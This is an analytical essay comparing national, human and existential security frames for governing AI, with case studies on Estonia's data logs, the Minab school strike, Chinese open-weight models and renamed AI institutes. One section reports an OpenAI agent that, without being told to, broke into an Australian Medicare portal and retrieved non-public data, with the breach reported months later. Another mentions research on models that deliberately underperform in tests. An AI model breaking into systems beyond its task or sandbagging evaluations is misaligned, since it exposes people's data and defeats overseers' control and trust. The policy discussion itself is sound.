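Estonia has built protections for citizens' data into its public databases. Its 1992 constitution gave people the right to see the personal data the government holds about them. A later law allows officials to ask a citizen for the same information only once, and requires a log of everything anyone does with it. When officials misused the system, the logs made it possible to investigate quickly. Cyberattacks in 2007 did not expose citizens' personal data.

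Such a system would let the journalist with the tapped phone see who had looked up her tax or health records. It would help her much less against the secret tap itself, which leaves no log that she can read. The Estonian design also relies on a government that wants citizens to check on it.

The third element is prevention. UNDP wants designers to build in privacy from the start and a person to oversee automated decisions. It also suggests that technology companies assess the effects on human rights when they evaluate their content rules. Prevention is cheaper than compensating people later, and compensation can't undo the harm of a wrongful arrest or a published medical record.

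Advocates of human security also look at how one harm leads to another. For example, algorithms that set the pace of work are first an economic concern, but they can also harm workers' health. US safety regulators found a disproportionate number of injuries among Amazon's warehouse workers, which UNDP's report links to pressure from these algorithms. Remedies can cause further harm too. Several governments have responded to hateful or false posts with new content controls and more surveillance, which endangers the political security of the people they meant to protect. UNDP warns that an action in the name of security can make one group safer at the expense of another. Tracing the effects of remedies is probably the most useful part of the method, and a national security agency could adopt it without changing its aims.

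In 2022 UNDP added solidarity, a commitment to work together across borders, to protection and empowerment. Solidarity is much less definite than the other two. UNDP acknowledges that people may find it inadequate and prefer something more binding, but replies that nobody can yet specify all the institutions that new threats will require. The UN's member states had also ruled out new legal obligations in 2012, so a looser commitment may have been the most UNDP could expect them to accept.

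### Who makes the case

UNDP's report is the fullest application of human security to AI by an organization that uses the term. Besides privacy by design and human oversight, it recommends more transparency about how algorithms reach decisions, limits on the data that employers collect, and more varied training data. It also suggests a global legal instrument to set standards for privacy, liability and informed consent. The report came out in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so the AI systems it discusses mostly sort, rank and recognize things. It mentions autonomous weapons but not AI agents that write and run software for days. UNDP returned to AI in a 2025 report on human development, which calls for more international cooperation on AI governance and for private innovation that serves public goals, according to the United Nations' *Alarming slowdown in human development*.

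Practitioners have also taken up the term. In June 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the UN Trust Fund for Human Security, which finances projects based on the concept, started an online forum for researchers and aid workers. SIPRI (2026) reports that the forum's October 20 session covered human security both as a basis for rules on AI and as a guide to using AI for development. Participants also heard about a guide that helps humanitarian organizations write internal rules for AI. The announcement contains no demands of governments or AI companies.

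Much of Corrigan's brief is also about AI as an aid to human security. One example is Project Jetson, which the UN's refugee agency uses to try to predict where people will flee. She adds that such tools should support human decisions, not replace them. Organizations that speak of human security have so far paid more attention to what AI can do for people in crises than to how governments should control the companies building the most capable systems.

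The Elders are more demanding, though their declaration of March 27, 2026 never uses the term "human security". The group consists of former political leaders, and the signatories include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Helen Clark, who once ran UNDP. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng also signed. They single out three areas for urgent action:

- peace and security, where they say that armies are putting commercial AI into weapons too early
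- the rule of law and human rights, including mass surveillance and discrimination
- the environment, above all the electricity and water that data centers use

The declaration calls for governments to regulate AI companies, for the UN to have an essential role, and for "AI safety" to include social, political and economic effects. It also rejects the claim that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety, which contradicts Aschenbrenner. It is less radical than UNDP on nationality, because it opens with a government's duty to protect its own citizens and only then describes AI as a shared global challenge.

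Pope Leo XIV also starts with the individual. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding "the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The date places AI in a tradition of Catholic teaching about labor and dignity that is a century older than UNDP's concept. Like The Elders, Leo shares that concept's concern for the person, but this does not make either of them an advocate of human security as a policy doctrine.

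### Whether human security ranks anything

In *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?* (2001), the political scientist Roland Paris called the concept of human security "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". He argued that policymakers have to choose among competing goals, and a concept that includes all of them doesn't help them choose. He proposed keeping the term only as a label for a field of research. E-International Relations' *The world cannot be at peace unless people have security* attributes a similar criticism to the scholar Khong, that by prioritizing everything, human security has prioritized nothing.

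The concept of human security has not become any narrower since Paris criticized it. UNDP's chapter on digital technology covers autonomous weapons, electronic waste from Bitcoin, wrongful criminal charges, and people who feel distracted by social media, without saying which matters most. The 2022 report also lists mental threats alongside physical ones.

One reply is to adopt the narrow version and deal only with violence and abuse. Corrigan does this, partly because threats to freedom from want are too numerous for a short brief, which rather supports Paris. Applied to AI, the narrow version would cover military targeting, surveillance and the deliberate release of a virus, but not taxi drivers or skin cancer software. It may not stay narrow, however. Canadian foreign policy concentrated on personal, political and community violence, yet GDRC, a development research center that compares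 official definitions, lists child abuse and a protectionist trading system among the threats Canada recognized. It is also unclear whether the narrow version covers an AI system that kills people when nobody ordered it to.

The other reply avoids that difficulty. Taylor Owen, in *Human Security – Conflict, Critique and Concensus* (2004), proposed classing threats as human security issues by their severity, not their cause. *Challenges and opportunities for defining and measuring human security* calls this a hybrid that considers a broad range of possible threats but requires each to pass a threshold. This suits AI, because a severe enough harm counts whether a company, an army or an accident caused it. Whether an unlikely and unprecedented catastrophe would pass the threshold depends on how one measures severity.

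If severity means the damage in the worst case, an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would easily meet the threshold. So would an asteroid strike, however improbable, and the threshold would again do very little to rank threats. If a threat must already be widespread, an AI catastrophe would not qualify until it was too late to prevent. That reading fits poorly with the emphasis on prevention, and UNDP itself counts deaths that have not happened yet. It warns that higher temperatures could kill about 40 million people by the end of the century even if countries cut emissions moderately. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity's existential threats now come mainly from people rather than nature. In 1994, by contrast, UNDP had dismissed the fear of nuclear suicide as exaggerated.

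A third measure is the expected number of deaths per year,

$$E = p \times N$$

where p is the chance of the catastrophe in a given year and N is the number of people it would kill. Before the pandemic, by UNDP's figures, about 1,205 people a day died by homicide, or 440,000 a year. With 8 billion people in the world, an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would have the same expected toll if its yearly chance were about 1 in 18,000. At one in a million the expected toll would be 8,000, less than a quarter of the number of civilians who died in armed conflict each year. At one in a thousand it would be 8 million, about 18 times the toll from homicide.

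A low-probability catastrophe can meet a severity threshold, but only if someone estimates its probability, and nobody can measure that well enough to choose between these cases. For those who accept the highest of the three figures, one risk would outweigh nearly everything else on UNDP's list, and their human security policy would have much the same priorities as a policy for protecting humanity as a whole.

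The threshold also excludes harms that matter to many advocates. Gild, a hiring platform for programmers, gave high scores to applicants who visited a Japanese comics site that women mostly avoided. A woman who misses one interview for this reason has suffered an injustice, but hardly a threat to the vital core of her life, and a strict threshold would leave her case to discrimination law. If most employers in her field bought the same program, she could lose her livelihood, and her case might then meet the threshold.

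## Two alternatives: protecting humanity as a whole, and ordinary regulation

One way to avoid the difficulty of ranking an AI catastrophe against other harms is to make humanity's survival the aim from the start. Another is to stop treating AI as a security matter and regulate it like medicines or aircraft.

### Existential security

In *Existential Security*, the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) proposed a security policy to protect humankind as a whole. He was concerned with "anthropogenic existential threats", dangers that people create and that could bring down civilization or kill everyone. An engineered virus or an AI system that escaped its operators' control could qualify, but an asteroid would not, because people don't cause it.

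The last column of the table follows Sears. The other two follow the usual practice of governments and the reports of UNDP and the 2003 commission.

| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The state | Individual people and their communities | Humankind |
| Main threats | Hostile states and armed groups | Violence, disease, poverty and repression, including by the victim's own state | Dangers of human origin that could end civilization or the species |
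| Means | Armed force, deterrence, intelligence work | Protection, empowerment and prevention | A broad range of capabilities, mutual restraint and resilience |
| Actors | The state and its allies | States, international organizations, charities and the people at risk | States and global political institutions |
| Time horizon | Mostly present rivalries and crises | Mostly the lives of people alive today | Many generations |

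In AI, mutual restraint could mean that no government lets AI systems do AI research without human supervision. Resilience could mean food stocks, or power grids that engineers can run by hand if the software fails.

Sears argued that both older frames have serious limitations, and that applying the national security frame could make existential threats worse. For example, a government that relies on nuclear deterrence accepts some chance of a war that destroys everyone, including its own citizens, in return for protection from attack the rest of the time. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, cites a war game about a US-China conflict over Taiwan in which three of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. Lewis-Jones concludes that existential security probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons.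 Someone who reasons this way would also be wary of threatening to sabotage data centers, since a mistaken attack on one could start a nuclear war.

Human security has a different limitation. Its advocates count harms person by person, so they see human extinction only as a very large number of deaths. They could still make preventing it a priority. In *Human Security and Existential Threats*, Nurse treats preventing existential threats as a key priority for human security, partly for the sake of future generations. But counting future generations changes the calculation a great deal, because extinction would also prevent them from ever living.

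### Protecting each person and protecting the species

Imagine that a government can afford one of two programs. The first would remove a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills 4 billion people and leaves the rest able to rebuild. The second would remove a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. Among the 8 billion people alive today, the first program prevents 40 million expected deaths and the second only 8 million. But extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. If F is the number of those people, and they count as much as the living, the second program is better when

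$$0.001 \times (8 \text{ billion} + F) > 0.01 \times 4 \text{ billion}$$

which means when F is above 32 billion. Lewis-Jones puts the possible number of future lives at billions or even trillions. The choice between the programs therefore depends on how much people who don't yet exist should count, and no security doctrine can settle that.

Both programs in that example help somebody. The conflict is harder when protecting the species means harming people now. Suppose AI improves until one person with a few ordinary computers can build a system that designs a virus able to kill everyone. Export controls on chips would no longer help, and the only way to find the builder in time might be to watch everybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered such a world in 2019. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, say his reasoning leads to "pervasive planetary surveillance" and preemptive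 policing.

A planner whose only aim is the survival of the species has a strong reason to build that surveillance system, but an advocate of human security has strong reasons to refuse. The journalist whose government reads her messages can now move to a country with better laws, but under planetary surveillance there would be no such country. The 2003 commission counted elementary freedoms as part of the vital core of human lives, so by its standard a policy that kept her alive but took those freedoms away would fail her. The advocate might accept some surveillance if the danger were great enough, but would first want courts that could stop its abuse.

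The depth of the conflict depends partly on how existential threats are defined. Sears's definition covers threats ranging from the collapse of civilization to extinction, and a worldwide police state could last for centuries without causing either. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development, which arguably covers such a state. A planner who used Bostrom's definition would have to weigh one existential danger against another, and might well side with the journalist. The conflict also depends on the technology. As long as the most dangerous systems take thousands of specialized chips to build, governments can track the chips without monitoring private messages.

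### Who can accept a claim on behalf of humanity

*Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) sets out the concept of macrosecuritization, in which many smaller security issues are understood as parts of one overarching danger. During the Cold War, for example, many governments treated a strike in one country and a coup in another as parts of a single global struggle. The Copenhagen School had earlier paid most attention to states, because states easily cast each other as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for claims about the whole world. A claim about survival needs an audience to accept it, and humanity has no parliament. Having outsiders to define themselves against also strengthens the sense of belonging among a state's citizens, and humanity as a whole has no outsiders.

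People have made such claims about AI anyway. In 2023, researchers and company executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Governments could act on the statement or ignore it, but none could accept it on behalf of all humanity.

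Lewis-Jones concludes that existential security can succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) argue in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that this is less hopeless than it sounds. A government that fears an AI-designed virus at home might require AI developers to limit their models' biological capabilities, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly. Both measures would make other countries safer too. Forcing AI companies to guard their model weights against Chinese spies would also make it harder for terrorists to get the weights. Biological weapons provide a precedent. States first dismantled their programs for national security reasons, in the American case to keep the weapons from spreading to adversaries, and only later negotiated a convention against them.

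Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells infer that the choice of referent object matters less than how people describe the threat and which measures they take. This is convincing for dangers that all governments share, but it does not help when a government fears its rival more than the technology. Sears later blamed this kind of rivalry for the failure of earlier attempts at macrosecuritization.

### Objections to speaking for humanity

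Hobson works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so his and Corry's criticism comes partly from inside the field. They credit Sears with making explicit what other writers on existential risk had left vague, but they doubt that anyone can apply the language of national security to humanity without carrying over its faults.

The first objection is to the word "humanity", which presents eight billion people as a single vulnerable population. People differ greatly in how much they contribute to extreme risks and how exposed they are to them. Those who spoke for humanity or civilization in the past also often excluded the people they called savages. A defender can answer that extinction would kill everyone, and that one can protect a whole population while asking who endangers it. Researchers have begun to ask this. A colleague's tribute, *Nathan Sears*, mentions work on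 who owns the means of destruction, who creates existential risk and in whose interest.

The answer works well for extinction but less well for a collapse, which rich people and countries would be more likely to survive. It also leaves out the burdens of prevention. If governments banned the release of capable models that anyone can download and run, the ban would barely affect Google, but a university in a poor country might lose the only advanced AI it could afford.

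A second objection comes from Hobson and Corry, who fear that emergency measures will spread and never end if officials respond to every risk to humanity as they would to a threat. A threat, such as an army at the border, is close, has a direct cause, and eventually passes or strikes, whereas risks can be distant and uncertain, and new ones always appear.

Research on climate change suggests that this is not inevitable. Oels (2012) finds no evidence that treating climate change as a security issue led to undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) likewise finds that apocalyptic images of climate change have rarely led to exceptional measures and have mostly supported ordinary risk management. But these findings are an awkward defense of existential security, because Sears adopted the language of security to justify exceptional measures.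 The comparison is also imperfect, since armies and intelligence agencies have much more use for advanced AI than for anything in climate policy.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Somebody has to decide what threatens humanity and how to respond, and Hobson and Corry expect that to be a "global security elite" acting within the existing hierarchy of states. Its members might sincerely confuse their own interests with everyone's. A defender can reply that national leaders do this too, and that mutual restraint, one of Sears's means, would bind the powerful states most because they have the most to give up. But voters can remove a national leader who abuses the word "security". Until someone proposes a convincing way for humanity to remove those who claim to act for it, the case for giving them exceptional powers is weak.

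### Keeping AI out of security politics

Another way to avoid the abuse of emergency powers is not to declare an emergency. Wæver took this view of security in general, and his phrase for it was "less security, more politics". His example was Eastern Europe during the Cold War, where communist governments could call almost any unwelcome contact with the West a security matter as a pretext for blocking it. Western politicians who wanted change tried to give them fewer pretexts by turning threats into problems that both sides could negotiate about.

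He applied the same reasoning to the environment, where activists had begun to use the word "security" to convey urgency. He collected several warnings against it:

- Environmental damage is mostly unintentional, whereas security policy developed to deal with hostile intentions.
- A centralized response by the state is often an inefficient way to deal with pollution.
- The word "security" encourages people to look for the danger abroad and overlook what they contribute themselves.

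The second and third warnings carry over to AI quite well. A secretive government program would be a poor way to find out that medical software fails on dark skin, and an American official who worries mainly about China may pay too little attention to accidents at American companies. The first warning fits risks that nobody intends, such as loss of control, but not deliberate harm by criminals and hostile governments, which the police and intelligence services exist partly to stop.

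Wæver's alternative was to treat the environment as an economic matter, so that producers and consumers have to include the damage in their accounts. The nearest equivalent for AI would be rules that make companies pay for the harm their systems cause.

Another position lies between emergency and business as usual. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. People defend themselves against threats, but they govern risks through precautions that may last for decades. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar distinction to compare climate policies, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted it for AI. The last row of the table applies the distinction to the AI system that finds flaws in software.

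| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials describe | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
| What they want to do | Defend against an outside danger | Improve governance and resilience | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions, including safety margins | Compromise with other aims |
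| Flaw-finding AI | Classify it and reserve it for the intelligence agencies | Delay its release until companies have repaired the flaws it found | Weigh the cost of testing it against the value of safer software |

Scholars disagree about whether the middle column belongs to security. Corry argued that the politics of risk is distinct from securitization and has its own advantages and dangers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call it "risk-based securitization". A government that requires safety tests before release would, on Corry's view, already have taken AI out of security politics in the Copenhagen sense. On Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's view, it would have chosen a milder form of securitization, and Wæver's worries would still apply to some extent.

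### Threat and risk in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the language Americans use about AI. They collected 25 "speech acts", meaning public texts by people or bodies with authority, from the US government, American technical and scientific organizations, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

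"Risk" appeared 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times, a ratio of about three to one. In passages about regulation the ratio was higher, at 66 to 7. "Risk" also outnumbered "threat" in passages about military use, by 27 to 11, which is close to the overall ratio. The military passages stood out for their talk of an adversary, which occurred 18 times with military use and once with regulation.

The contrast was clearest between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Regulation made up 20.3 percent of the codes in the order and 3.3 percent in the report, while military matters made up 1.6 percent in the order and 10.7 percent in the report. The commission also referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language,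 which is plausible, since Congress had set up the commission to think about national security.

Most of the technical and scientific texts presented AI as a danger to humanity, though in different ways. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, wrote of catastrophic risk in their statements and called for international governance without emergency powers. This slightly weakens Hobson and Corry's second objection, because it shows that people can make humanity the referent object and still use the language of risk. Aschenbrenner's essays were an exception because they presented the "free world" as the thing to protect and China as the main threat.

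The study can't show how common either kind of language is. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so texts about AI in schools or farming were unlikely to be included. Only two of the 25 texts were ordinary politics, and a different selection would probably have produced many more. They also noticed that threat language was more common under the first Trump administration and risk language under Biden, but they had too few documents to draw a conclusion.

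Counting codes also measures a text's subject as much as its writer's aims. The highest share for military matters, 43.7 percent, came from a report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which informs members of Congress. A report on that subject has to discuss armies whether or not its writer wants emergency powers. The Center for AI Safety's statement uses the word "risk", but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat language because it mentions extinction and compares AI to nuclear war. Another reader might have classed it differently.

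Above all, the study describes language but doesn't test whether officials who speak of threats go on to act more secretly than those who speak of risks. Their actions may depend more on their country's institutions than on the words they use. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that AI has become a security issue in all three but that their policies differ. The American approach treats threats as probabilities to manage through assessment, mitigation and market-based rules. The Chinese approach treats them as challenges to social stability and national development, and relies on comprehensive state control.

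### Whether ordinary rules are enough

Many proposals for governing AI can be defended without presenting AI as a threat to survival. Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the largest models to report on their training and the results of safety tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug companies and aircraft makers routinely accept similar duties. They think governments would probably have to securitize AI before people would accept a system in which a government or an international agency registers, monitors and controls every AI model above a certain capability. Anyone who believes that only such a system would prevent a catastrophe therefore has a reason to use the language of security despite its drawbacks.

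The language of risk has drawbacks too. It can spread a vague and lasting sense of insecurity and lead people to watch and censor themselves. It can also be hard to recognize. Rhinard and colleagues found that some governments presented precautionary security measures on climate as "business as usual", and voters are less likely to debate a measure that looks routine.

Routine lawmaking may also be too slow for AI. If progress sped up tenfold, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that treating AI as a national security issue may allow swift action in some settings. They also concede that ordinary rules would have to keep up with the technology, but they don't explain how legislators would achieve this.

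A government can act fast without suspending normal politics if the law already gives it the power. In March 2019, US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX under ordinary aviation law, three days after its second fatal crash. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials have no comparable power over an AI system that has escaped its operators. Congress could grant one in advance, after open debate and with review by the courts, but it would work only inside the United States and only for dangers that Congress had foreseen. Aviation regulators also had two crashes to learn from, but nobody could improve the rules after an AI disaster that killed everyone.

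## What each frame puts first and what it neglects

People who agree on every fact about an AI hazard can still disagree about how urgent it is, because they measure the damage differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which builds on meetings that the federation and the Future of Life Institute held, analyzes AI with a formula that is familiar in national security work:

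$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence}$$

Threat covers whoever or whatever could cause harm, including their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the harm that results. Consider three hazards:

- **Theft:** foreign spies copy the weights of a country's best military AI model.
- **Hospital error:** a flaw in widely used medical software leads doctors to give the wrong treatment.
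- **Escape:** an AI agent gets out of its developer's control and copies itself to other computers.

The numbers in the next two tables are invented. Threat is the chance that the hazard arises in a given year, and vulnerability is the chance that the safeguards then fail. The last three columns give different measures of the consequence.

| Hazard | Threat | Vulnerability | Loss to the state's position, out of 100 | People killed or badly injured | Chance of human extinction |
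|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Hospital error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Escape | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Multiplying the three terms gives the risk per year:

| Hazard | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | **12 points** | 200 people | 1 in 500 million |
| Hospital error | 1 point | **10,000 people** | 0 |
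| Escape | 1.8 points | 2,000 people | **1 in 50 million** |

Each frame puts a different hazard first, although threat and vulnerability are the same throughout. The frame enters through consequence.

The human security ranking also depends on the chance of extinction, because the count of victims includes expected deaths. If an escape had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, that would add about 800,000 victims on average and raise its yearly risk to about 17,800 people, so it would rank above hospital error. The national security ranking would barely change, because a state can't lose more than 100 points.

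Officials rarely apply the formula this neatly. The Federation of American Scientists lists casualties, escalation, disruption, lost trust and institutional damage as consequences, and the formula gives no way to weigh them against each other. The frame can also affect the value given to threat. Nobody intends a hospital error, so an analyst who looks only for hostile actors might enter zero, and the calculated risk would then be zero however many patients died.

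### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the government 83 days after the breach, on September 10, at an address for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

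An official looking for foreign enemies would have had trouble classifying this breach, because the intruder came from a company in an allied country and nobody had told it to attack anything. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that Australia's cyber agency warned in October about hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea using AI. Those hackers may well be the greater danger, but watching them would not have revealed the breach.

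The government did recognize that it had a different kind of problem. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review, and its *Terms of Reference* attributes the incident to "mis-aligned activity" by an OpenAI model. The review covered reporting duties, coordination between agencies, the obligations of AI companies, penalties and the defense of government networks. Its listed topics did not include how patients would find out if an agent had read their records. The government has kept the full review private, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

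An advocate of human security would begin with those patients, treat the exposure of their medical histories as the threat, and hold both OpenAI and the agency that ran a faulty portal responsible. The remedy would include promptly notifying the people affected and giving them a way to claim compensation. But OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read personal information or patients' records, and Albanese called the direct effects minor. A policy that acts only on severe harm to people would have given this incident low priority, even though the agent had broken in without being told to and its developer took nearly two months to record it.

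The planned remedies are mostly ordinary regulation. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for refusing independent checks or reporting incidents late. The review also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent" for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. But according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), officials were asked only to consider reporting deadlines, and the recommendations create no new duty. Albanese gave no direct answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

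### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that an Associated Press investigation found that at least one American missile hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, while Iranian state media put the toll at 168. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The US government rejects the mission's findings and has not directly accepted responsibility.

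AI's part in the strike is much less certain. The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, whose sources took part in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary of that account, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labeled the school as a site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting system, then included it among the recommended targets, and some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

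Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, according to Newsweek. If the records were wrong, officers without AI could have made the same mistake. But Maven had cut the work of proposing targets from hours to minutes, which left less time for anyone to notice a school.

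For a commander concerned with national security, the threat was Iran's armed forces, and the strike was a damaging error in fighting them. Responsibility belongs to the chain of command, and the remedy is more accurate targeting. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. These changes might prevent another strike like Minab, though it's odd to use more AI before anyone has established what it did in that strike. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim. Wars differ too much to prove that Maven caused the rise in deaths, but the rise makes the advocates' claim harder to accept.

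For the families in Minab, the threat was the way the US military chose its targets. On this view, the US government is responsible, and perhaps its software suppliers are too. The remedies would include the reparations the UN mission called for, a published inquiry, and bringing back the military's specialists in civilian harm, who did not assess the school before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts.

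The human security view can also neglect some deaths here. Slower targeting would give Iranian crews more time to fire missiles, which also kill people, and an investigator who counts only the victims of American strikes would miss those deaths. The frame doesn't require this omission, since it covers victims of any nationality. The UN mission, for example, also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people.

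### Chinese models and chatbot lawsuits

The first of the next two cases is urgent for national security but hard to place under human security, and the second is the reverse.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Companies like these models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customize. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairmen called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

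In this account, China is the threat, and the companies share responsibility because they put price ahead of security. The remedy makes sense for a power grid, because nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to rule out hidden behavior. It does less for ordinary people, because a fraudster can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model as easily as from a Chinese one. A company can also run a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers, without sending customers' data to China.

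An advocate of human security would test every open-weight model for the harm it could do, whatever country it came from, and might point out that a rural clinic abroad may be able to afford no other kind. But someone who looks for injured people will find few here, and may overlook what worries the chairmen. If thousands of companies build on Chinese models and a crisis over Taiwan cuts off the updates, the United States will have a serious problem that no one could have predicted by counting victims beforehand.

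The lawsuits against OpenAI concern harm to individuals. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

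If the allegations are true, the threat is a product, the company is responsible, and the obvious remedies are a safer design and compensation. A suicide is severe enough to meet any human security threshold, though a bad answer about a rash is not. There is hardly a national security case, because no enemy is involved and the state is no weaker. Someone preoccupied with the race against China might see the lawsuits as the problem, because they take up a leading American developer's time and money.

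Looking only at victims leaves out evidence here too. Courts hear from families who lost someone, but seldom from people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a doctor, so the lawsuits can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall. The attorneys general also didn't need a theory of security, because they could sue a company for misleading its customers without deciding whether the danger was national.

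### The renamed institutes

In these cases a frame could change priorities, but governments might choose the same priorities whatever words they use. Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, which allows a rough test.

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its founding document, the government assigned it to study misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, described the new focus in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) as harms with "a clear perpetrator": biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the new focus excluded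 bias and freedom of speech.

The Center for AI Policy explained the change by noting that safety usually concerns things that may fail, such as aircraft, while security concerns attackers. It warned that studying only misuse was like worrying about the pilot but not about whether the airplane was safe. AI that malfunctioned in a power grid or on a battlefield could be devastating even without an attacker.

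That warning was reasonable, but the institute kept loss of control in its mandate. Under its new name, it has studied how to detect AI models that deliberately underperform in tests, a danger that involves no human perpetrator. It dropped bias, which was also in the original mandate. An advocate of human security would regret that, because biased software can leave people without a diagnosis or a job.

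The American change went further. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute to address risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its announcement, the department gave priority to demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also told the center to look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Protecting individual rights was no longer among the center's stated aims. That autumn the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which included a test of how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

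The agendas changed roughly as one would expect from the two frames, but it is harder to say whether the new names caused this. In the United States, a new administration chose both the name and the tasks, and may have wanted the tasks before it chose the name. The shift had also begun under the old name, since the American institute set up a task force on AI testing for national security in November 2024. The British case suggests that researchers can keep working on a danger that doesn't fit their institute's new name, at least when officials consider it serious.

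### The vocabulary of AI policy

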